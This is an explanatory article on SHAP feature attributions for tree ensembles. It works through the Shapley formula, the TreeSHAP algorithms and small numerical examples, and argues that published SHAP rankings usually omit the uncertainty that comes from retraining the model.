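# Why SHAP values are usually reported as point estimates, and what is lost by ignoring their uncertainty

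## What is a SHAP value, and how is it computed for a tree model?

A SHAP value is a number that credits one input of a machine-learning model with a share of one prediction. Suppose a model estimates a person's risk of death from age, sex, blood pressure and a few dozen lab results, and its estimate for one patient is well above its average estimate. The patient's SHAP values divide that difference among the inputs. Age and blood pressure might get positive values, and a healthy cholesterol level might get a negative one. Practitioners call the inputs features, and any number that credits a feature with part of a model's output is an attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as one kind of attribution, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

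SHAP values are especially popular for models made of decision trees because software can compute them exactly for these models, often in a fraction of a second. Papers and dashboards usually report the values without any measure of uncertainty. But retraining the same kind of model on slightly different data changes the values, sometimes enough to reorder the features. Whether that omission matters depends on what a SHAP value measures.

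### Trees, forests and boosted trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold (is systolic blood pressure at most 140?) and sends a row of data left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the predicted number. A training algorithm chooses the tests, usually greedily, taking the split at each node that most reduces the error at that step. The number in a leaf is typically the average outcome of the training rows that ended up there. A small tree is easy to read but not very stable. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that small perturbations of the training data can change a tree significantly, and its attributions with it.

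A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often hundreds. Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced the method in 2001, made the trees differ by training each one on its own random draw of the rows and letting each split choose only from a random handful of features. Because the trees differ, their errors partly cancel in the average.

Gradient boosting adds trees up instead of averaging them. The first tree makes a rough prediction, the next one fits the errors that remain, and so on, with every tree's contribution shrunk so that no single tree does much. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known libraries. Boosted models can get very large. For a dataset of 14,407 people and 79 features, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a mortality model with 6,765 trees, each at most four tests deep and each grown on a random half of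 the rows. Nobody can read 6,765 flowcharts, hence the demand for attributions. (The name tree ensemble covers forests and boosted trees alike.)

### The Shapley formula

The sharing rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then have to split the proceeds. For SHAP the players are the features and the proceeds are the prediction. With $N$ the set of all $M$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

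$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a coalition, a set of features whose values are known, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The value function $v$ defines the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in that output when feature $i$ joins $S$.

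The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are revealed one at a time in random order. With three features there are six orders. Feature $i$ comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other features. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders.

Shapley proved that only this formula has four properties at once. Efficiency means that the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the prediction minus the baseline. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. The null-player property gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two, and that multiplying a model by a constant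 multiplies the shares by that constant. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains linearity with wages. Someone who works at two companies should earn the sum of the two salaries, and slacking at one should not affect pay at the other.

The SHAP literature often justifies the formula with a property called consistency instead. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that older importance measures for trees violate consistency, including "gain", which credits a feature with the error reduction at its splits. In the paper's example of two small trees, cough matters more in the second tree than in the first, but gain still ranks it below fever in the second.

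### What the model outputs when a feature is unknown

Shapley's proof takes $v$ as given, but a model with 79 inputs cannot run on only three of them. To define $v$ for a model, we have to decide what it means for an input to be "unknown", and for trees there are two common choices.

The interventional value function fills the gaps from background data, a set of rows that stands for the population. Keep the known features at the values of the row under explanation, copy the unknown ones from a background row, run the model on the mixture, and average over all $n$ background rows:

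$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the row under explanation, $z^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th background row and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. Statisticians know this average as a partial dependence function, which is how Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) treat it in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*. The mixtures ignore any correlation between features, so some of them can be odd creatures, such as a pregnant patient with the sex of a male background row. The choice of background rows also affects the answer. Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, a guide to one explanation library, recommends trying several ways of choosing them before putting explanations into use.

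The path-dependent value function needs no background data because it uses the training-row counts stored in the tree. The calculation starts at the top of the tree and follows the row's own branch at each node that tests a known feature. If a node tests an unknown feature, the calculation goes down both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of the node's training rows that took it.

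SHAP, the Python package that most people use for this, computes the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent variant otherwise. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 rows of background data. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), the path-dependent variant is more widely used in practice. Researchers dispute which value function is right.

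### A tree small enough to do by hand

For example, suppose a tree has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 10 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of feature values are equally common in the background data. The row to explain is (1,1), where the tree outputs 10.

With nothing known, the model outputs 10 for a quarter of the background and 0 for the rest, so $v(\varnothing) = 2.5$. That is the baseline. If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, half the background rows supply $x_2 = 1$, so the average output is 5. Knowing only $x_2 = 1$ gives 5 as well, and knowing both gives 10. There are two orders of appearance. When $x_1$ comes first it lifts the output from 2.5 to 5, and when it comes second it lifts it from 5 to 10:

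$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(5-2.5) + \tfrac12(10-5) = 1.25 + 2.5 = 3.75$$

By symmetry $\phi_2$ is 3.75 too. The two add up to 7.5, which is 10 minus 2.5, as efficiency requires.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee used this tree with every output multiplied by eight. In their version, fever and cough together raise a risk score from its average of 20 to 80, and SHAP gives each symptom 30 of the 60 points. The researchers also asked 34 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the 60 points, and the most common answer was an equal split. This is only mild support for the formula, because the symmetry in this case makes an equal split look obvious.

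The interventional and path-dependent value functions give the same result here if the features are independent, but not if they are correlated. Suppose the two features agree in 80% of rows, so that (1,1) and (0,0) each make up 40% of the data and the mixed rows 10% each. The baseline becomes 4. The interventional calculation treats the features alike and gives each of them 3. The path-dependent calculation depends on the order of the splits. Suppose the tree tests $x_1$ at the top and $x_2$ below it. If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the calculation follows that branch, where 80% of the training rows have $x_2 = 1$, so the value is 8. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, it averages over the top split, which sends half the training rows to a prediction of 0, so the value is 5. The resulting SHAP values are 4.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

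If $x_2$ is at the top instead, the SHAP values swap, although the tree makes exactly the same predictions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller example, with two trees that compute the same function but for which path-dependent SHAP ranks different features highest over a non-negligible part of the data. Liu and colleagues proved that when features are correlated, the path-dependent values can fail to converge to the interventional ones even with unlimited background data.

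### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the coalitions

Two features have four coalitions, but a hundred have about $10^{30}$, which is too many to go through one by one. Methods that work for any kind of model usually sample some of the coalitions, so their results vary from run to run. TreeSHAP is a family of algorithms that use the structure of trees to compute the exact sum without going through every coalition. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) contained an early version of the path-dependent algorithm, and *Explainable AI for Trees* later added an interventional one.

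The interventional version is the easier one to follow, and Laberge and Pequignot supplied the proof that it works. Compare the row under explanation, $x$, with a single background row, $z$, and look at one path from the top of the tree to one leaf. If some test on the path fails for both rows, no mixture of them can reach the leaf, and the path contributes nothing. A feature whose tests both rows pass makes no difference on this path, so it is a null player and drops out. What remains are $a$ features for which only $x$ passes and $b$ features for which only $z$ passes. A mixture reaches the leaf only if it takes all of the $a$ features from $x$ and all of the $b$ features from $z$. (If one feature would have to come from both rows, the leaf is again out of reach.)

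So, among the features that still matter, exactly one coalition reaches the leaf. The long sum collapses to a single term per feature. For a leaf with value $w$, each of the $a$ features receives

$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,w$$

and each of the $b$ features receives $-\dfrac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,w$. The algorithm walks down the tree, keeps track of which features belong to which group, and adds these amounts at the leaves.

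We can check this on the small tree, where only one leaf has a nonzero value, 10. Against the background row (0,0), both features belong to the first group, so $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and each gets 5. Against (0,1), only $x_1$ differs, so it gets the full 10. Against (1,0) and (1,1), $x_1$ does not differ, so it gets 0. The average for $x_1$ is 3.75, the same as before, but we did not have to list the coalitions.

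The path-dependent version uses no background rows. It descends the tree once, tracking what proportion of all coalitions flows down to each node. Because a coalition's Shapley weight depends on its size, the algorithm keeps a separate tally for each size. At each leaf, it removes the features from the tallies one at a time to calculate their contributions. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this reduces the number of steps from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$, which no longer grows exponentially with the number of features, $M$. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

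Later work has mostly made this computation faster. According to its release notes, XGBoost 3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026) switched to the method of Wettenstein and colleagues, which rewrites the Shapley sum as an integral and evaluates the integrand at eight fixed points. Eight points are enough to reach the rounding limit of single-precision numbers. On twelve test models, the new method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the older code on a CPU.

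These calculations handle one tree at a time, but they extend to ensembles because SHAP values are linear in the model. A boosted model is a sum of trees, so a feature's SHAP value in the model is the sum of its SHAP values in the trees. For a random forest, it is the average. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) notes that the algorithms for ensembles apply the same procedure to each tree. With the interventional value function, a tree that never tests a feature adds zero to that feature's total, which saves a good deal of computation.

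Linearity holds only for the quantity that the trees add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, XGBoost's trees add up log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so by default the SHAP values are in units of log-odds rather than probability. A SHAP value of 0.5 from such a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds, not 50 percentage points to the probability.

### From single rows to a ranking

So far each SHAP value belongs to one feature in one row. Explaining many rows gives a matrix with a line for each row and a column for each feature. For the small tree, with independent features, the whole matrix fits in a table:

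| Row explained | Output | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 10 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

In the row (1,0), $x_1$ gets positive credit even though the output is 0, because $x_1 = 1$ on its own raises the expected output above the baseline. Adding $x_2 = 0$ then lowers the expected output to 0.

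A plain average of either column is zero, since the positive and negative values cancel. The usual summary therefore drops the signs first. Mean absolute SHAP for feature $j$ over $n$ rows is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr|$$

and here it equals 2.5 for both features. Sorting features by this number gives the global ranking that most papers report. The ranking is an average over whichever rows the analyst chose to explain, so a different set of rows can give a different one even when the model stays put.

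The two standard plots of SHAP values are the bar chart and the beeswarm plot. The bar chart, documented on SHAP's *bar plot* page, has one bar per feature, with a length equal to the feature's mean absolute SHAP value. The longest bar is at the top, and ten bars are shown by default. The beeswarm plot gives each feature a line, with one dot for each row of data. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low, and dots pile up where many rows have similar SHAP values. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, the default order, also by mean absolute SHAP, favours broad average effects over rare large ones. In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found that many lab results had SHAP values near zero for almost everybody and very large for a few people. A bar chart doesn't show these long right tails because it plots only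 each feature's mean.

The width of a beeswarm plot shows how much a feature's SHAP value differs between people under one model. Readers can easily mistake this spread for uncertainty, but it contains no information about how much one person's value would differ under another model.

The small tree also shows that a slight change in the data can decide a ranking. Its two features tie exactly, but if 52% of the rows had $x_2 = 1$ instead of 50%, the bars would measure 2.60 for $x_1$ and 2.50 for $x_2$, and the chart would put $x_1$ on top.

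### Point estimates, standard errors and the bootstrap

A point estimate is a single number given for an unknown quantity, with no indication of how far off it might be. Calling a number an estimate requires saying what it estimates. Suppose an analyst doesn't know that the features of the small tree are fair coins, and has only 100 background rows. The SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1,1) is then the average of 100 amounts, each of them 5, 10 or 0 as in the check above. If that average is 3.9, it is a point estimate of the value that the full population would give, which is 3.75.

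A different sample of 100 background rows would have given a slightly different average. The standard error measures this variation. It is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated samples, which is about 0.41 here. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many rows would halve it, and 1,000 rows would reduce it to about 0.13.

A confidence interval is a range calculated from an estimate and its standard error. The common 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it, here from roughly 3.1 to 4.7. If we took many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, though any particular interval either contains it or does not. Error bars on a chart usually show such an interval, but sometimes they show one standard error either side of the estimate, so the caption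 should specify which.

The standard error of a plain average has a textbook formula. Many other quantities, such as a feature's place in a ranking, have no convenient formula, so their standard errors are usually estimated with the bootstrap. If the dataset has 100 rows, we draw 100 rows from it at random with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. We recompute the quantity on the new set and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of the thousand results estimates the standard error, and the range that holds the middle 95% can serve as a rough confidence interval.

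The interval's meaning depends on what the analyst redraws. Redrawing background rows for a finished tree takes little compute and measures only the effect of having a limited background sample. The analyst can also redraw the training rows, refit the whole ensemble on each draw and recompute the SHAP values. This takes a training run per draw and measures how much the values differ between retrained models. The 0.41 includes none of this second kind of spread, because the tree never changed.

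## Why are SHAP values usually reported without error bars?

Published SHAP rankings rarely come with an interval of any kind. The closest thing to a count is a small survey of biomedical papers in *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024). It covered 33 of the 38 papers found by searching PubMed for work from the first week of April 2024 that mentioned both SHAP and machine learning. About 85% of the 33 showed a SHAP summary plot. Only one applied any statistics to its SHAP values, and it used them in a principal component analysis (which compresses many columns into a few) without testing the values themselves. Most of the papers that showed only part of a ranking cut it off at 10, 15 or 20 features and gave no reason. One week is a small sample, but if that week was typical, zero out of 33 puts a 95% upper limit of about 9% on the share of such papers that tested their SHAP values.

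There seems to be no systematic count of how many SHAP rankings are reported with and without intervals. Larger reviews have counted other things. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported some explanation method. SHAP was the most common, and the usual output was a global feature ranking. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that 10 of 62 studies checked whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly. This check tests one model on similar patients, so it doesn't show how the explanations would change if the model were retrained.

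A recent paper on sepsis in children reports uncertainty more fully for its model's performance than for its SHAP values. In *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on seven laboratory measurements from 601 children, 101 of whom died. They reported an AUC of 0.803, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a child who died than to one who survived. Using 1,000 bootstrap samples, they gave the AUC a 95% interval of 0.683 to 0.893. They also refitted the model on 100 random splits of the data and reported how much the AUC and six other performance measures varied. They presented the SHAP ranking as a bar chart of mean absolute values, and the main text gives no interval for any bar or any position in the ranking.

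Computing SHAP values for each of those 100 refitted models would have taken almost no time, because the final model has only 50 trees, each at most two tests deep. Some researchers do take this step. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for global importance, and *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* (2026) bootstraps its SHAP ranking.

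### Nothing prompts the user to report one

TreeSHAP returns the same values each time it is run on the same model and row, whereas sampling-based explainers can give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that refuses someone a loan. One run of the explainer ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same network and application, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Anyone who reruns such an explainer will notice the variation, but a TreeSHAP user would have to retrain the model to see any, and few people retrain a finished model just to check.

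The standard software doesn't prompt users to consider uncertainty either. SHAP's documentation describes its tree explainer as "fast and exact", and the main function returns an array with one number per row and feature (and per output, if the model has several). By default, it also checks that the SHAP values and the baseline add up to the model's output. This check is useful for catching bugs, but a model that would look completely different after retraining can still pass it. The explainer cannot measure retraining variability because it receives only a trained model and, optionally, some background rows, not the training procedure.

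*RoSHAP* (2026) notes that in classical linear models, *p*-values and *t*-tests can be used to assess each feature, under parametric assumptions. A simple formula gives the standard error of a coefficient from a single fit, so regression software can print it next to the coefficient. There is no equally simple formula for the standard errors of a tree ensemble's SHAP values.

### Exact for which target?

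A computed number is exact only relative to a target, the quantity it is supposed to equal. A SHAP value can have at least three targets, and TreeSHAP is exact for only one of them.

Let $\phi_i(x; f)$ be the SHAP value of feature $i$ in row $x$ under model $f$, with the value function and background held fixed, and let $\hat f$ be the model the analyst trained. The fixed-model target is $\phi_i(x; \hat f)$, the SHAP value of that one model.

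The training-procedure target is the average of $\phi_i(x; \hat f)$ over all the models that the same procedure would produce from new data samples and random seeds. With the interventional value function, SHAP values are linear in the model, so this target equals $\phi_i(x; \bar f)$, where $\bar f$ is the average of those models' predictions.

The population target is $\phi_i(x; \mu_0)$, where $\mu_0(x)$ is the true average outcome among all cases with features $x$. The function $\mu_0$ is unknown, and no trained model equals it exactly. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, distinguish this target from the SHAP value of a fixed model. They argue that a doctor deciding which of a patient's attributes to consider before prescribing a risky drug wants to know about patients, and so needs a measure that explains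 the process that generated the data.

For the interventional value function, linearity also splits the gap between what TreeSHAP returns and the population target into two parts:

$$\phi_i(x;\hat f) - \phi_i(x;\mu_0) = \phi_i(x;\hat f - \bar f) + \phi_i(x;\bar f - \mu_0)$$

The first part comes from the randomness of one training run, and retraining the model many times reveals its typical size. The second part is the procedure's systematic error, which retraining doesn't reveal because every retrained model shares it.

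The small tree from before gives a numerical example. Suppose the true average outcome is 10 for the row (1,1) and 0 otherwise, and the features are independent fair coin flips. The training procedure shrinks leaf values, as boosting does, so the value of the leaf for (1,1) averages 8 across training samples. In this run it is 8.8. The SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1,1) is always three eighths of that leaf's value.

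| Target | Question | SHAP value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-model | How did this model reach its output? | 3.30 |
| Training-procedure | What would this procedure give on average? | 3.00 |
| Population | How does the true average outcome depend on $x_1$? | 3.75 |

TreeSHAP returns 3.30, which is the correct answer to the first question but is 0.30 too high for the second and 0.45 too low for the third.

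Even for a fixed model, the target depends on the background data. Hwang and colleagues treat the background as part of the target's definition, so changing it changes the target. On this view, an analyst who picks 100 background rows and specifies which ones has an exact answer. If the 100 rows are meant to represent a whole population, the answer has a sampling error, like the standard error of 0.41 in the earlier example.

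### Rounding error in very deep trees

TreeSHAP is mathematically exact, but in some implementations rounding errors can become very large. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on five text-classification datasets with 5,000 word features each, then checked whether the SHAP values and the baseline added up to each prediction. These forests predict probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. On the four datasets where trees could grow 100 tests deep, the sums from the SHAP package and from a faster variant called FastTreeSHAP were off by around $10^9$ in the worst case, and those from Linear TreeSHAP were off by at least $10^{186}$.

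Linear TreeSHAP gets its speed by evaluating a polynomial at chosen points and then solving for its coefficients. Solving for them amplifies rounding errors, and the effect grows with the polynomial's degree. In a synthetic test with ten features, the method's error grew from about $10^{-13}$ for forests with 10 leaves to about 10 for forests with 10,000 leaves. Mohammadi and colleagues propose a method that integrates the polynomial without solving for its coefficients, and its error stayed within about $10^{-13}$. They were comparing their own method with its rivals, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

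Few users of tabular data need to worry about this breakdown. It did not occur on the fifth text dataset, where the trees were at most 20 tests deep. The sepsis model's trees are two tests deep, and those in the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues are four deep. The SHAP package's additivity check should also flag an error of this size, unless the user has switched it off or is explaining an output that the check doesn't cover. On graphics cards, which often use lower-precision numbers, Mohammadi and colleagues found discrepancies of a few millionths. For ordinary boosted trees, rounding error is far too small to justify an error bar.

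### Why the dots in a beeswarm plot are not error bars

Each dot in a beeswarm plot shows a feature's SHAP value for a different row under the same model, such as a different child in Chen and colleagues' plot. Because each feature's dots look much like the scatter of repeated measurements, the plot may make the missing intervals harder to notice.

In the small tree with independent features, the SHAP values of $x_1$ range from −3.75 to 3.75 across the four possible rows. The cloud is this wide even though we know the tree and the population completely, so nothing is uncertain. Conversely, suppose the tree built from one training sample never tests $x_2$. With the interventional value function, every dot for $x_2$ is then at exactly zero and the cloud has no width, even though a slightly different sample might have produced a tree that tests $x_2$ first.

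The cloud and a standard error also respond differently to sample size. Explaining ten times as many patients would shrink a standard error by a factor of about three, but it would make the cloud denser and generally no narrower, since the patients still differ as much as before.

Statistical tests on SHAP values can have the same problem. The software that Kim and colleagues built ranks features by mean absolute SHAP and tests whether each pair of neighbours in the ranking differs significantly, with the rows as the sample. It then uses the significant gaps to decide how many features deserve attention, which is more careful than cutting the list at ten. But the *p*-value mainly reflects the uncertainty from sampling patients. With enough rows, almost any gap between two features in a fixed model becomes significant, even if the next training run would reverse their order. Kim and colleagues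 pool rows from five cross-validated models, so their tests include some variation between models, but cannot separate it from variation between patients.

### Cost, theory and guidelines

The direct way to measure how much SHAP values vary with retraining is to retrain the model several times and recompute them. How long this takes depends on the model. With sampling-based explainers, computing the explanations alone can take a long time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics card to explain 9,000 loan applicants once, and five runs took five times as long. TreeSHAP eliminates most of the explanation time, but the models still have to be trained.

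Training a model like the one for sepsis takes very little computing time. Repeating the full analysis would take longer, because Chen and colleagues compared twelve algorithms, tuned each by grid search and then cut 17 candidate features to seven. Their 100 refits skipped these steps and kept the seven features and the settings fixed, so they understate how much the whole procedure might vary. If a complete run takes an hour, 1,000 bootstrap repetitions take about six weeks on one machine, and 100 take about four days. Computing time is therefore a fair reason to omit error bars for a large, heavily tuned model, but a weak one for a few dozen shallow trees.

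Valid theory also came late. In October 2026, nine years after Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, Whitehouse and colleagues wrote that no method existed for confidence intervals on mean absolute SHAP as a population target. Using the trained model in place of $\mu_0$, averaging the results and applying the usual standard error formula doesn't give valid intervals, because the model's own error carries over into the average. The model's typical error would have to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of training rows $n$ grows, and even the error of a correctly specified linear regression doesn't shrink that fast. Whitehouse and colleagues supply a corrected estimator and point to earlier methods for related quantities, including the SHAP value at a single chosen point.

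The lack of theory probably didn't hold back many applied researchers. Chen and colleagues bootstrapped their AUC and could have bootstrapped their SHAP ranking the same way, without a theorem about the result. The lack of theory better explains why software developers have not built an interval into the standard output, since they would have had no general formula to program.

Reporting guidelines could supply the missing prompt to include error bars. The main one for clinical prediction models is the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item checklist of minimum requirements that covers both regression and machine learning. According to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026), two of its items require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation. A bar chart without intervals could be accepted as a transparent explanation.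 The same article advises researchers to confirm the robustness of SHAP results with other explanation methods, such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. But two methods can agree perfectly about a model that would change if it were retrained, so this check doesn't replace refitting.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, offer a 14-item checklist specifically for explanations and say that the field has no standardised metrics for evaluating them. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (2026) is more explicit. It recommends that researchers bootstrap their SHAP values, report the confidence intervals or variances, and measure how well the explanations reproduce across cross-validation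 folds, because cancer records have many features and often few events, which can make SHAP values change a lot from one resample to the next.

### The case for leaving the error bar off

There is also a principled reason to report a single number. Suppose a lender's tree model rejects a loan application, and an auditor wants to know how the model produced that output. Once the auditor has chosen a value function and background data, the model has exactly one set of SHAP values for the application, and TreeSHAP computes it. Other models the lender might have trained had no part in the decision.

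An error bar from retraining could mislead this auditor. Suppose loan duration lowered the applicant's log-odds of approval by 0.9 in the deployed model, but its SHAP value ranges from −1.0 to +0.1 across retrained models. Because that interval includes zero, the auditor could take it to mean that loan duration may not have mattered, even though it did in the decision under audit. The error bar could mislead a developer in the same way when they are trying to find out why yesterday's model made a strange prediction.

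Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2025) disagree in *UbiQTree*, at least for high-risk uses. They object that current practice treats TreeSHAP values as point estimates and ignores the variability that comes from training. They state as a theorem that a SHAP point estimate lacks a measure of variance over possible training datasets, and that this violates a reliability requirement for high-risk systems. The first claim is trivial, since it is true of any single number, and the second doesn't follow if the question is about one deployed model, because variance over other training datasets is then irrelevant.

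The defence fails when someone uses the SHAP value to draw a conclusion about anything other than that model. Even careful researchers can easily do this. Chen and colleagues warn several times that SHAP values describe the model's predictions and are not evidence of causes, but their discussion gives a physiological rationale for each of the seven measurements. They suggest, based on the high SHAP importance of INR, a measure of blood clotting, that clotting abnormalities may carry valuable information about the risk of death in children with sepsis. This claim is about children, so its target is the population one. Another 601 children might have put the seven bars in a different order, and readers cannot judge from the chart how different it would be.

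The defence also doesn't cover plans that depend on a future model. A hospital that uses the ranking to decide which laboratory tests to keep for the next version of a model is assuming that the ranking will still hold after retraining. Similarly, asking for a shorter loan makes sense for the rejected applicant if loan duration counted against the application, but if the lender retrains the model before the applicant tries again, loan duration may count for much less.

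*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (2023) goes further, arguing that if a model's predictions change a lot when researchers refit it on bootstrap samples, any attempt to explain the model is futile, especially for individual patients, and its SHAP values will be unstable and probably misleading. This is too strong for the auditor, since an erratic model's output still has an exact breakdown, but it seems about right for a doctor treating a patient. If refitted versions of a model give the same child a risk of anywhere between 5% and 40%, an exact account of how one version got to 40% mostly explains a number that the doctor shouldn't rely on.

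## What makes a SHAP value vary?

Two teams that study the same question with the same software can get different SHAP values for at least seven reasons. Even if the teams share one trained model, they may explain different rows, use different background data, or approximate the Shapley sum by sampling. The other reasons apply only when each team trains its own model, so they don't affect the fixed-model target.

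| Source of variation | What differs between runs | Targets affected | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows explained | The rows averaged into mean absolute SHAP | All three | Explaining more rows |
| Background sample | The rows that fill in unknown features | All three | More background rows |
| Approximation error | The coalitions that a sampling method tries | All three | More coalitions, or TreeSHAP |
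| Training sample | The cases the model learns from | Training-procedure, population | More training rows |
| Outcome noise | The outcomes recorded for those cases | Training-procedure, population | More training rows |
| Random seeds | Random choices during training | Training-procedure, population | Averaging over seeds |
| Tuning choices | Settings such as tree depth | Training-procedure, population | Nothing automatic |

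### Rows explained and background rows

The choice of rows to explain affects the feature ranking but not any single SHAP value. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained one XGBoost model on bike-sharing data and ranked its features on 1,000 separate samples of 50 rows, using exact SHAP values. One ranking came up in 69.4% of the samples, and another, which placed "working day" and "month" differently, came up in 29.1%. They define a feature's true rank as the one that an infinite sample of rows would give with the trained model held fixed.

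In the small tree with independent features, the bars for the two features are equally long over the whole population. In a sample, the bar for $x_1$ is longer whenever the row (0,1) appears more often than (1,0). With 50 rows, the two counts match only about 8% of the time, so about 92% of samples rank one feature above the other even though the two are tied in the population.

Background rows also affect the individual values, which is why the earlier example had a standard error of 0.41. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background samples gave more stable SHAP values and rankings, though it tested only one dataset and one deep-learning model. It recommends using as large a background sample as possible, even the whole training set.

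Compressing the background into cluster centres with the k-means algorithm takes less computation. Hwang and colleagues found that this makes the results of repeated runs much more similar, but it also changes the background and therefore the values being estimated. For a decision tree trained on credit data, they compared each explanation's top three features with those from the full training set. The difference exceeded their threshold in 89% of comparisons with k-means, and in only 6% with randomly drawn rows.

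### Sampling error in KernelSHAP and BayesSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for models of any kind, treats the Shapley values as coefficients of a regression. It chooses coalitions at random, computes the value function for each, and fits a sum with one coefficient per feature:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

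The fit must also reproduce $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(N)$ exactly. The coefficients equal the Shapley values when the sum includes every coalition, but only approximate them when it includes a random selection of coalitions.

The original method gave no measure of this error. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) derived an unbiased version of the estimator whose variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled coalitions, and can be estimated from the same samples. The original version is less variable but harder to analyse, so they compute several independent estimates from $m$ coalitions each and multiply the variance among them by $m/n$. The variance estimate gives a 95% interval for each SHAP value and a stopping rule, such as sampling until the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values.

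*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesSHAP, a Bayesian version of the same regression. It returns credible intervals, ranges that contain the value with a stated probability if the method's assumptions hold. Slack and colleagues trained one random forest on criminal-justice records and another on German credit data. They computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbed inputs and checked how often these contained the values computed from 10,000. The rates were 87.9% and 89.6%, respectively, so on these two datasets the intervals were somewhat too narrow even for their intended purpose, although Slack and colleagues call the method well calibrated.

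Neither method retrains the model. Both take the trained model and the value function as given and vary only which inputs they try. For example, suppose we estimate the SHAP value of $x_1$ in the small tree by drawing random orders of the two features. Each order contributes either 2.5 or 5, so the standard error is 0.125 after 100 draws and approaches zero with more. Now suppose two training runs give the tree's one nonzero leaf the values 8.8 and 8. With unlimited draws, the sampler returns 3.30 for one model and 3.00 for the other. The interval around each estimate has zero width, so neither interval contains the other model's value.

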